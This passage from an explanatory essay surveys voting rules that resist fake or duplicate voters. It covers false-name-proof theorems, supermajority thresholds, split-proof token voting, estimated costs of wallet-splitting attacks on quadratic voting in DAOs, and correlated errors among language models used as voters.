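Majority rule fails even the weaker version, because in the earlier example Dee needed only two extra names to turn a 3–2 vote for Yes into a 4–3 vote for No. A two-thirds requirement fails too. If six of ten voters want a change, one of them can add two names and reach eight of twelve. In general, if m of n voters support a change and add k names, their share becomes (m + k)/(n + k). With enough names, they can bring this share as close to 100 percent as they like, so they can meet any requirement except unanimity.

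*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies all the voting rules, including those that use chance, that meet four conditions. The rule must ignore voters' names and treat the options alike, and no voter may gain by casting extra ballots of any kind or by staying home (the last condition is called participation). With two options, the most responsive such rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The only others are versions of this rule that sometimes ignore the ballots altogether.

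To see why, let p(a, b) be the probability that option A wins with a votes for A and b for B. If A has at least one vote, a voter who cast one must not gain by casting another, so p(a + 1, b) can't be higher than p(a, b). It can't be lower either, or A's next supporter would do better not to vote. The two are therefore equal, and the same holds for votes for B. So p(100, 1) = p(99, 1) = … = p(1, 1), which is ½ because the rule treats the options alike.

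A vote of 100 to 1 therefore ends in a coin toss. If a stranger in a DAO proposes to pay themselves the whole treasury and everyone else votes against it, the stranger has an even chance of getting the money. The rule uses only the ballots, and 100 people can cast the same ballots as one person with 100 accounts. So the rule can deny that person an advantage only if it also counts the 100 people's votes as one.

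With three or more options, the rule draws two at random and applies the same procedure to that pair. If there are three options, even one that every voter ranks first wins only two-thirds of the time, because the draw leaves it out the other third.

### When extra ballots cost something

Conitzer's result assumes that extra ballots are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that everyone's first ballot is free and each further one costs c, because it takes, say, another e-mail account. They measure c on a scale where seeing one's favourite option win is worth 1. Their best rule for two options still lets a unanimous vote win outright. Otherwise, if A has a votes and B has b, with a at least as large as b, A wins with probability

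½ + c(a − b), up to a maximum of 1.

Each extra ballot costs c and raises its side's chance of winning by at most c. If c = 0.15, the 3–2 vote for Yes gives Yes a 65 percent chance of winning. If Dee adds two names, No leads 4–3 and its chance rises from 35 to 65 percent. That gain is worth 0.30 to Dee, which equals the cost of the two ballots. Running all seven copies would make No certain to win, but Dee would pay 0.90 for the six extra ballots and gain 0.65.

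The outcome is random only when the margin is smaller than 1/(2c), or about 3.3 votes at this price. Margins are rarely that small in a large electorate, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability that the rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If c is at least ½, the rule is the same as majority rule.

This is much better than a coin toss when the vote is split 100 to 1, but c depends on both the price of an account and what winning is worth. The rule needs c to be no higher than any voter's actual cost, so the voter with the most to gain determines it. If someone stands to make $1 million from a vote and can add agents for $1 each, c is one millionth, and an option is sure to win only if it leads by 500,000 votes.

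The rule also assumes that voters do not share costs. At 2–2 with c = 0.15, A's two supporters could each add one ballot. At 4–2, A's chance is 80 percent instead of 50, so each gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Members of a DAO, who already share a treasury, could easily make such an agreement. To remove the temptation, Wagman and Conitzer reduce what each vote adds as a side grows, since a larger group can split the bill more ways. With a votes against b, A's chance of winning becomes

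½ + c(1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1.

For large numbers of voters, the sum depends on the ratio of the two sides, so a larger electorate with the same ratio no longer makes the majority more likely to win. Protecting a vote against groups that share costs therefore makes the result mostly random again. With c = 0.1, an option that two million people support and one million oppose wins only about 57 percent of the time.

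### One vote is enough, or every vote is needed

A group that dislikes leaving decisions to chance can use a rule that treats the options differently. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, study groups that choose any number of items from a list, such as projects to fund. "Separable" means that each voter considers a project good or bad regardless of what else the group picks. The rule must be false-name-proof, must never reward a dishonest ballot, and must leave every selection possible. They prove that, for each project, either one vote must always be enough for approval or approval must always require every vote.

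Votes on a single project show how the proof works. Earlier work had shown that the honesty requirement leads to a quota, the number of votes a project needs, which may vary with the number of ballots. The quota is 1 when there is one ballot and either 1 or 2 when there are two.

Suppose the quota for two ballots is 1, so that a project passes with one Yes and one No. If the quota rose to 2 with three ballots, the No voter could defeat the project by voting twice, so it has to stay at 1. Now suppose the quota for two ballots is 2, so that the project fails with one Yes and one No. If the quota stayed at 2 with three ballots, the Yes voter could pass the project by voting twice, so it has to rise to 3. The same reasoning applies each time a ballot is added.

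Seven copies give Dee no advantage under either rule, but most other voters' votes don't affect the outcome either. A single agent can approve a grant to itself if one vote is enough, or block all spending if every vote is needed. Fioravanti and Massó call the surviving rules unappealing for large groups.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti drop the honesty requirement and ask only that nobody gains by repeating a ballot or by not voting. Any rule that meets these two conditions must count identical ballots once. If Dee casts the same ballot under a second name, the result can't get better for Dee, because the rule is false-name-proof. It can't get worse either, because the second name might belong to another voter with Dee's preferences, who would then have gained by not voting. If nobody's preferences contain ties, the result must therefore stay the same.

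Some rules that count identical ballots only once are less extreme than a veto. One that Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe approves a project if it appears in more than half of the *different* ballots. Suppose one voter wants only a bridge and another wants nothing. The bridge is on one of two different ballots and fails, however often its supporter repeats the vote. But if the supporter also submits a ballot for the bridge and a park, the bridge is on two of three different ballots and passes, while the park fails. An attacker can therefore manipulate this rule by making the copies' ballots slightly different. The rule also counts the ballots of a thousand neighbours who all want just the bridge as one ballot.

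Even fewer rules pass both tests if voters care about combinations of candidates. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would gladly hire either of two professors but expects chaos if the department hires both. If voters may have any preferences of this kind, no rule that uses only each voter's favourite selection can pass both tests, treat the candidates alike and leave every selection possible.

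Favouring one option in advance works somewhat better when a group chooses a number, such as a fee. A 2011 result by Todo and colleagues, which Fioravanti and Massó describe, covers voters who each have an ideal number and prefer results closer to it. Every false-name-proof rule that treats voters alike and never passes over a result they would all prefer starts from a default. With n voters, the rule adds n − 1 ballots for the default and takes the median, so the result differs from the default only when all the voters want to move in the same direction. If the default is 5 and the voters want 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the result is 6. If one of them wants 4 instead, the result is 5.

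### A supermajority against a limited share of fakes

A default becomes more useful if the group can assume that most of its voters are genuine. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) treats the status quo as an option that is always on the ballot. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) use this idea against fake or duplicate voters in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*. They want a rule with both safety, meaning that fakes can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness, meaning that genuine voters can change it even if the fakes object. Safety isn't enough by itself because a rule that never changed anything would satisfy it.

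Suppose that a share s of n voters are fake and everyone votes. In the worst case for safety, all sn fakes support a change. More than half of the (1 − s)n genuine voters must then support it too, so the total has to exceed

sn + (1 − s)n/2 = (½ + s/2)n.

A change therefore needs more than ½ + s/2 of all votes. With a lower threshold, the fakes could pass a change with the support of slightly less than half of the genuine voters.

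In the worst case for liveness, all the fakes oppose the change, and the genuine voters have at most a share 1 − s of the votes. They can pass the threshold only if 1 − s is greater than ½ + s/2, so s must be less than ⅓. At exactly ⅓, even a unanimous vote by the genuine voters only equals the threshold.

With s = 0.2 and 1,000 voters, 200 are fake and 800 are genuine. A change needs at least 601 votes. If all the fake voters support it, it also needs 401 genuine votes, a bare majority of the 800. If they all oppose it, it needs 601 genuine votes, just over 75 percent.

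| Share of fakes | A change needs more than | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | 55% | more than 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | 65% | more than 92.9% |
| One third | 66.7% | impossible |

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) presents this as a way around the earlier impossibility results. It does get around them, but only by guaranteeing less. The rule is not false-name-proof. If 58 percent support a change and the threshold is 60, a supporter still gains by adding enough false names. The guarantee holds only while the true share of fakes stays within the assumed limit, and the rule does not enforce that limit.

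In the example with Dee's seven agents, six of the eleven agents are extra, so s is about 0.55 and the threshold is about 77 percent. Dee and Cai together have eight votes, or 73 percent, which is not enough to pass a change. But Dee alone could block any change the others wanted. Moltbook has 88 agents per known principal, so if each principal had one legitimate account, s would be about 0.99 and hardly anything could pass.

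The group therefore has to know roughly how large s is. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin of safety. If 40 of 400 sampled voters turn out to be fake, the estimate is 10 percent, and adding two standard errors raises it to 13 percent, which gives a threshold of 56.5 percent. This is much less work than checking everyone, and it spares most voters an intrusive check. But someone must still be able to recognise a fake. The paper's example is looking at the voter's Facebook profile, which would reveal little about an AI agent. The estimate also goes out of date if someone starts a thousand new agents after the sample is taken, so the group would have to close its register first.

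Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon extend the method to choosing among several proposals and to choosing a number. Among several proposals, a winner must beat the status quo and each serious rival by the same supermajority. For a number, suppose a fee is now 10, five voters want 8, 11, 12, 15 and 40, and one of the five may be fake. The ordinary median is 12. Because that would raise the fee, the rule treats the largest vote, 40, as the fake and drops it. That leaves four votes, so the rule adds the current fee to make the number of votes odd. The median of 8, 10, 11, 12 and 15 is 11, so the fee rises to 11. A single fake voter could not have pushed the fee above the genuine voters' median.

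All of these rules need a status quo that the group can safely keep. They therefore suit a constitution or a treasury better than a dispute between two traders, where a default would favour one of them before anyone had heard the case. They also help attackers who benefit from inaction, such as someone exploiting a flaw in a DAO's software, because they make repairs hard to approve.

### Fakes vote and people stay at home

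The ⅓ limit assumes that every genuine voter takes part. Meir's *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* argues that low participation is normal and that a few keen voters often decide for everyone else. Low participation reduces only the genuine vote, because whoever pays for fake voters will make sure they vote.

Suppose only 400 of the 800 genuine voters turn out, along with all 200 fakes. If the threshold remains 60 percent of ballots cast, a change needs 361 of 600 votes. The rule is no longer safe, because the fakes supply 200 of those votes and the change can pass with only 161 genuine ones, just over 40 percent of the genuine turnout.

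*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* (Meir, Talmon and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding virtual votes for the status quo, which works with any voting rule. In a simple majority vote, the group can add one virtual vote for every suspected fake. At full turnout, this gives the same result as the supermajority. With 1,000 voters and 200 virtual votes, Yes must lead No by more than 200, which again takes 601 Yes votes.

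The method still works when turnout falls, but liveness suffers. With 400 genuine voters and 200 fakes in favour, the 200 virtual votes cancel out the fakes, and the change passes only if more than half of the 400 support it. If the fakes oppose the change, Yes votes must outnumber 200 fake votes and 200 virtual ones, so all 400 genuine voters can only tie. More than half of the genuine electorate would have to turn out, even if everyone who did supported the change. With 10 percent fakes, a turnout of just over 22 percent would be enough if all of them agreed.

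Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest that people who don't want to vote could delegate. AI agents that vote on their owners' behalf, like the stewards Buterin proposed, might raise genuine turnout to nearly 100 percent. This would help only if the group could distinguish each owner's one steward from extra copies.

### When the extra name has a mind of its own

All these theorems assume that a real voter controls the names. In the definition of false-name-proofness, that voter has one set of preferences, and only that voter's gain matters. The extra names have no interests of their own, so a rule that ignores them does them no harm. This describes Dee's agents well.

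A copy with goals of its own, such as one of Schwitzgebel's 200 unmerged duplicates, is a new voter. The theorems handle this case badly because their rules depend only on the ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti's argument for ignoring repeated ballots relies on the possibility that a second name belongs to a separate voter who agrees with the first. A rule that gives no weight to Dee's spare accounts therefore also gives no extra weight to an independent copy that agrees with its original.

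The supermajority rule can handle such copies, but somebody must first decide whether they are genuine or fake, because the mathematics takes that decision as given. Suppose again that the 200 settle in a town with 100 human adults. If the town counts them all as genuine, s is 0 and a change needs 151 of 300 votes, so the 200 can govern without any human votes. If it counts them all as fakes, s is ⅔ and a change needs 251 votes, which must include at least 51 humans and at least 151 of the 200.

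The cost model has a similar gap. Wagman and Conitzer make the first ballot free because most people already have an account, and charge only for accounts that someone opens to vote. A firm with seven agents for seven jobs already has the accounts, so its six extra ballots are free. If the copies are independent, nobody is buying votes. The charge meant to deter false names therefore applies in neither case. To close the gap, the rule could charge every agent for its ballot, but then independent copies would have to pay for a vote that humans get free.

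## Theorems on votes in proportion to a resource

A group that can't tell real voters from extra accounts can instead allocate votes by a resource that costs money, such as tokens or computing power. It needs a rule f that gives f(x) votes to an account with x units of the resource. Under "one token, one vote", f(x) = x, and under quadratic voting, f(x) = √x. The same mathematics applies to any resource that people can divide among accounts.

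### Why only a straight line resists both splitting and merging

Someone with x + y tokens gets f(x + y) votes from one account and f(x) + f(y) votes from two. A rule is split-proof if f(x + y) is never smaller than f(x) + f(y), and merge-proof if it is never larger. A rule that passes both tests must therefore satisfy

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all x and y. Mathematicians call such a rule additive, and it leaves a designer almost no choice. Sixty tokens must give 60 times as many votes as one token. Half a token must give half as many, because two halves make a whole, and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. Some additive functions behave wildly between the fractions, but Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, use a known result that excludes them here: an additive function with a floor or a ceiling on even a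 short interval is a straight line. Votes can't fall below zero, so f(x) = kx for some constant k.

Curved rules fail one test or the other. Under a concave rule, such as the square root, each further token adds fewer votes than the last, so people gain by splitting their tokens among several accounts. A cap on votes per account is also concave. If no account may cast more than 20 votes, Cai can put the 60 tokens from the earlier example into three accounts and still cast 60 votes. Under a convex rule that gives zero votes for zero tokens, such as f(x) = x², people gain by merging. Ada, Ben and Eli, with 10 tokens each, would have 300 votes in total if they voted separately but 900 if they pooled their tokens. A rule with steps, such as one vote for every full 10 tokens, also rewards merging, for the same reason that GenLayer's minimum deposit does.

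An election depends on each side's share of the votes, and a rule could calculate shares from everyone's holdings at once. Such a rule must still make shares proportional to holdings if no one is to gain by splitting or merging them. De Frutos (1999) proved this in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* for the division of a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. A married couple can present their two claims as one, and a bank can spread its claim among subsidiaries. The only rule that never rewards either move is to pay creditors in proportion to their claims. The proof doesn't assume that creditors with equal claims get equal payments, because that follows from the other conditions.

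Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, found a similar pattern in queues. Users can wait less by splitting their jobs if a machine does the shortest jobs first, or by merging them if it does the longest first. Every fixed method of ordering jobs rewards splitting, merging, or both. A lottery weighted by job size rewards neither, as long as users care only about their average wait.

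### The axioms behind Bitcoin's rewards

Bitcoin pays for computing power in proportion. Computers called miners race to solve a puzzle like the one in Douceur's computing test, and the winner adds a block of transactions to the ledger and collects a reward. A miner with 10 percent of the computing power wins about 10 percent of the rewards. The technology would allow other formulas, because the network could estimate each miner's power by counting solutions to many easier puzzles. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which formulas would satisfy these conditions:

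- No miner's expected reward is negative.
- The expected rewards add up to the whole reward for the block.
- Rewards depend on miners' computing power and not on their names.
- No miner gains by dividing its power among several accounts.
- No group of miners can all gain by pooling their power and sharing the proceeds in proportion to what each put in.

Only the proportional rule satisfies all five. Consider three miners with computing power 3, 1 and 1. If the largest miner splits into three accounts of 1, there are five identical accounts, and each must get a fifth of the reward, so the large miner gets three fifths. If its single account earned less than that, the miner would gain by splitting. If it earned more, three miners with a power of 1 each would gain by pooling. The single account must therefore earn exactly three fifths, and the two small miners get a fifth each. The general proof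 applies this argument to one large miner after another.

Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, derived the same rule from three axioms: miners are anonymous, they have no incentive to consolidate, and they have no incentive to assume several fake identities. Any system that satisfies all three must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin.

The three-miner argument works just as well if the accounts are dividing votes instead of money, but some of the other results change. Chen and colleagues also considered rules that may hold back part of the reward. Every such rule that meets a slightly stronger condition against pooling multiplies all the proportional shares by the same factor, which may rise with the total computing power. In a vote, this factor doesn't affect whether Yes beats No. It matters only for a fixed target, such as a quorum of 1,000 votes.

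Both papers also prove an impossibility result for miners who dislike risk. A small miner may wait years for a reward, so it would rather join a pool and receive a small, steady income. No rule that awards each block's whole reward to one miner by lottery can remove this incentive without rewarding fake accounts. Chen and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the system divides each reward in fixed shares. DAOs normally hand out votes in fixed shares too, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them, but it could apply to a system that picks a single decision-maker at random, with odds that depend on stake.

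A greater difference is that people can't divide a win in a vote the way they can divide money. If two holders each have 30 percent of the tokens and agree to vote together, they win every majority vote. The rule is still merge-proof, because they have no more votes in total than before. But they have far more power, and no formula for allocating votes can stop people from forming a bloc.

### Quadratic voting with unlimited wallets

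Many DAO designers dislike proportional votes because large holders dominate them. Quadratic voting appeals to them because a holder with 100 times as many tokens gets only ten times as many votes. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that it has attractive properties, but they assumed that each voter has a single verified identity. On most blockchains, anyone can open any number of wallets. Supporters of quadratic voting reply that fees and minimum balances make it impractical to split tokens among many wallets.

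Researchers at Circle, a company that issues digital dollars, tested this reply. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, model an attacker who has a tokens and wants as many votes as possible. The attacker pays a setup cost p once. Each wallet then costs s to fill and v to vote with, or c = s + v in total, and may need a minimum balance m. With n wallets that hold w₁, …, wₙ tokens, the attacker has f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ) votes and must stay within the budget:

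w₁ + … + wₙ + nc + p ≤ a.

Their broadest result covers every rule that depends only on wallet balances. If a permitted balance w earns some votes, an attacker can fill (a − p)/(w + c) wallets with that balance, rounded down, because each costs w + c. Each wallet then earns f(w) votes. An attacker with twice the budget can fill about twice as many wallets, so the votes an attacker can get grow at least in proportion to the attacker's tokens. Bennett and colleagues define a plutocratic rule this way. Fees and minimum balances slow the growth but don't make it less than linear.

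For concave rules, they also work out the attacker's best plan. Wallets should all hold the same amount, because a token adds more votes to a small wallet than to a large one. Under quadratic voting, 100 tokens split 90–10 between two wallets give 12.6 votes, and split evenly they give 14.1. What remains is to choose the balance w. Ignoring rounding, the total is

(a − p) · f(w)/(w + c),

so the attacker picks the w that gives the most votes per token spent. The best w is the same for every large budget. Under quadratic voting it equals c, which means that half the money goes into the wallets and half goes on fees. The attacker then has

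(a − p)/(2√c) votes.

Suppose someone has 10,000 tokens, and each wallet costs 0.01 tokens to create, with no fixed setup cost. If they honestly use one wallet, they have √10,000 = 100 votes. If they split their tokens, they can spend 5,000 creating 500,000 wallets and put 0.01 of the remaining tokens in each. Each wallet has √0.01 = 0.1 votes, so they have 50,000 votes in total, 500 times as many.

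The splitter spends 5,000 tokens on fees to reach this maximum, but spending far less still gives a large advantage. With 10,000 wallets, the fees total only 100 tokens and the splitter has about 9,950 votes, almost 100 times as many as the honest holder. Raising the fee per wallet, c, helps little because the splitter's maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of c, so quadrupling c only halves the maximum. It would fall to the honest holder's 100 votes only if each wallet cost 2,500 tokens, and at that price nobody with fewer than 2,500 tokens could vote.

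Rules that limit the voting power of large balances more strongly are even easier to exploit. If votes equal the fourth root of tokens, the honest holder has 10 votes and the splitter can have about 180,000.

Circle's *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a blog post on the same research, explains why this leaves honest members worse off than one token, one vote would. Honest members could split their tokens too, and if everyone split optimally, votes would again be roughly proportional to tokens. But few people will spend half their savings on fees to vote on a proposal, whereas an attacker who expects to empty the treasury will.

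### Fifty past votes, replayed

Bennett and colleagues then estimated what such an attack would cost, using the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs: ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum; Compound, a lending service; Uniswap, an exchange; and Arbitrum and ZKsync, two networks built on top of Ethereum. For each proposal, they converted every voter's recorded balance into votes under four rules, added up the votes on all sides, and calculated the money an attacker would need to match the total. They used token prices and network fees from around the time of each proposal. The exercise is hypothetical, since these DAOs give each token one vote.

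| DAO | One token, one vote | Quadratic | Reduction under quadratic voting | Logarithmic | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times | $3,300 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times | $2,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times | $4,300 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times | $4,900 | $1,300 |

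On Uniswap, the same $74,900 in a single wallet would give only 1/259 of the votes needed. Since votes grow with the square root of tokens, a buyer with one wallet would need roughly 259² times as much money, or about $5 billion. Quadratic voting therefore makes Uniswap much harder to capture with one wallet, but thousands of times cheaper to capture by splitting tokens among many. The formula implies that a buyer who splits would use about 134,000 wallets, each with about 28 cents in tokens and 28 cents in fees.

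The model assumes that nobody reacts to this. On a public ledger, members might notice 134,000 new wallets with nearly identical balances, and most large DAOs wait between a vote and its execution. But to respond, someone must have the authority to exclude those wallets and be able to distinguish them from real newcomers' wallets.

More members could also vote against the attacker. Typically, holders vote with only about 5 percent of a DAO's tokens. The attacker's cost rises in proportion to the honest votes, so if the holders of all the other tokens also voted and resembled the current voters, the Uniswap attack would cost about $1.5 million. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that turnout could rise but expect the attacker to keep an overwhelming advantage.

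Anyone who tried to buy $302.6 million of Uniswap's tokens would drive up the price, so the true cost under one token, one vote is probably higher than the table shows. But that buyer could sell the tokens afterwards, while the splitter never gets the fees back. The reductions in the table compare how much money an attacker must have, which may be very different from how much the attacker loses.

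The estimates also depend on low transaction fees. If fees rose a hundredfold, the attack on Uniswap would cost ten times as much, about $750,000. The attack itself might push fees up, since 134,000 wallets would have to receive tokens and vote within a limited time.

Another weakness is that the records list voting addresses, and one address may vote with tokens delegated by many holders. Suppose a delegate represents 10,000 people with 100 tokens each. Under quadratic voting the delegate has 1,000 votes, but the 10,000 people would have 100,000 if they voted directly. Under a real quadratic rule, more of them might do so, which would make the attack more expensive. Even a hundredfold increase would leave the cost of the Uniswap attack at about $7.5 million, far below $302.6 million.

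### Fees, delays and verified people

Bennett and colleagues assess three kinds of defence, one of which is to make splitting more expensive or slower. A DAO could require a bond for each wallet, count the balances that wallets held months ago, or give more weight to tokens held in the same wallet for a long time. These measures can stop an attacker who acts on impulse, but a patient attacker can fill the wallets months in advance and get a refundable bond back afterwards. To confiscate the bonds of fake voters, the DAO must first decide which voters are fake.

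Fees that rise with each extra wallet would work better. If an owner's first wallet cost one token, the second two and the third three, then 500,000 wallets would cost about 125 billion tokens. But the DAO would have to know that one person owned all the wallets. Otherwise it would charge one token for each, as if they belonged to 500,000 different people.

Another defence is to give votes only to verified people. Quadratic voting could then work as its inventors intended, since nobody could have more than one account. Bennett and colleagues call this necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can buy or fake credentials. If anyone can buy a credential, verification only adds to the cost of each wallet. At $10 per credential, the Uniswap attack would cost about $450,000 and need some 22,000 credentials. Their limited supply might then protect the DAO better than their price. Existing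 checks may also require honest users to give up privacy, or leave some unable to enrol.

Quadratic voting would not be the best rule for every decision even if identity checks were perfect. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* shows that quadratic voting can do worse than one token, one vote when voters are uncertain. Each additional vote takes more tokens than the last, which can discourage well-informed voters from casting as many votes as their information warrants. This matters most when a vote is meant to pool information.

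The remaining defence is to combine several rules. A proposal might need both a majority under quadratic voting and the support of a minimum number of verified people. Someone with 134,000 wallets but only one verified identity could not then pass a proposal alone. A DAO could also require the approval of a second chamber that counts tokens one for one. An attacker would then have to buy as many tokens as under ordinary token voting, but so would anyone else who wanted to pass a proposal that the large holders oppose.

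### The most equal rule that resists splitting

Under any split-proof rule, Cai's 60 tokens must earn at least as many votes in one account as in six accounts of 10. Hence

f(60) ≥ 6 · f(10),

and Cai has at least six times as many votes as Ada. Proportional voting gives Cai exactly six times as many, and convex rules give more. A concave rule promises Cai less than six times as many, but Cai can get around it by splitting. Without identity checks, one token, one vote is therefore as equal as a split-proof rule based on tokens can be.

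*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about who runs a blockchain. It defines a "Sybil cost" as the extra amount one person pays to run several nodes (computers that help operate the network), compared with what several people would pay to run one each. An ordinary fee is not a Sybil cost, because it is charged for every node, no matter who owns the node. If a Sybil cost exists, a suitable reward system can lead to equal power. If it doesn't, the chance of getting close to equal power depends on the gap between rich and poor participants, and is almost zero when the gap is large. Kwon and colleagues found that the smallest participant in Bitcoin had less than a hundred-millionth of the largest one's computing power. They knew of no way to impose a Sybil cost without a trusted third party.

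A closed list of voters makes it possible to divide votes more equally. Ju and colleagues study groups whose members can move claims among themselves but can't add new names. Equal shares are safe in such groups because moving tokens doesn't change the number of people on the list. Mixtures of equal and proportional shares are also safe. If the five people in the example divided half the votes equally and half in proportion to tokens, Cai would have 40 percent and everyone else 15. But if Cai could add names, each new account would collect part of the equal half without holding any tokens, so someone has to make sure that nobody is on the list twice.

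When votes are proportional to a resource, the rich also pay less per decision the more often a group votes. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, calculate the cost of holding as much influence as s participants for T periods. With stake, an attacker buys the tokens once and can use them in every later vote, so the purchase price doesn't depend on T. If Cai's 60 tokens decide one vote this year, they can decide 100 votes over the next decade at no extra cost. The same holds for any resource that people can divide, add up, reuse and move between identities.

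The cost grows in proportion to both s and T only if each participant must supply something new every period, and nobody can store or transfer it. An hour of a person's attention is an example, and Idena's simultaneous puzzles require something close to it. Maleki and colleagues add that such a scheme works only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't produce them. If an AI agent can solve the puzzles, its owner can run a thousand copies at once, and the test again measures computing power.

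## Discounting the votes of near-copies

A fork that starts from the same model as its original but has read different documents falls somewhere between a duplicate and an independent voter. Several researchers have proposed weighting votes by how similar the voters are, so that near-copies count for less and nobody has to decide which ones are genuine. This works best in votes that pool information, because statisticians can calculate how much information a correlated vote adds.

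### What a correlated vote is worth

Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated group therefore does as well as an independent group of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

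members, which is its effective number of voters. A thousand agents with r = 0.6 are worth 1,000/600.4, or about 1.7. Ten such agents are already worth 1.6, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/r. At 0.72, the correlation Bara measured between repeated readings of one source, the ceiling is 1.4.

The formula is exact for averages and approximate for yes-or-no votes. It also shows how much copies weaken a group when each gets a full vote. In a group of four independent agents and seven perfect copies, 21 of the 55 pairs have a correlation of 1, so the average correlation is 0.38 and the eleven agents are equivalent to only 2.3 independent voters. If the seven copies share one vote, the group is equivalent to five. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.6 instead, the seven together should get 7/(1 + 6 × 0.6), or about 1.5 votes.

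### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies may not avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the study controlled for company and size.

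When models make the same errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

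The formula requires correlations between voters' errors, not these agreement rates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured those correlations for nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, in 1,000 cases that 100 people had also judged. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0 percent, and its best member reached 71.8 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

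Some questions are hard for everyone, so even independent judges would tend to get the same ones wrong. Kohli controlled for this by grouping cases according to how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7 percent of the shortfall, or about 14 percent with finer groups. The company behind a model also made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

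*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models together would count as 1.2 independent voters. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs.

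Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports a newer test of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, that still found more shared failures than chance would produce. So even agents from rival companies are partial copies of each other in a vote that pools information.

### Square roots for blocs

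In 1946 the statistician Lionel Penrose worked out how many votes to give a bloc whose members always vote together. *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of *Plurality* by Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and others, explains the reasoning. If 10,000 people vote independently and either side is equally likely to win, most of their votes cancel out, and the typical lead is around √10,000 = 100 votes. A bloc of 100 identical votes therefore has about as much influence as all those people, so a delegate who speaks for 10,000 people should have 100 votes. The European Union weights its member states roughly this way in some decisions.

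Penrose's rule gives Dee's seven copies √7, or about 2.65, votes. With Cai's vote, No still wins, 3.65 to 3, but Dee needs five copies to win instead of three. Dee's votes also keep growing with the number of copies, reaching 100 at 10,000 copies, whereas the effective number of voters levels off at 1/r. The rule assumes that a bloc of 10,000 represents 10,000 people, but Dee's copies all represent the same person.

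Plurality says the square-root rule is right only if each bloc is perfectly united and has no ties to other blocs. For other cases, it suggests "correlation discounting", which would reduce votes according to how closely voters are connected.

### Discounts for pairs and groups

The first working versions of that idea come from quadratic funding, a method related to quadratic voting that uses a common pool to subsidize donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If two people give $100 each, it gets (10 + 10)² = $400, of which $200 is subsidy. If one person gives $200, there is no subsidy. Someone with two accounts can therefore donate to their own fake project and collect the subsidy.

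Vitalik Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (2019) starts by multiplying out the square. Each pair of donors i and j turns out to add 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to a project's subsidy, where c is what each gave. Buterin multiplies that amount by

M/(M + T),

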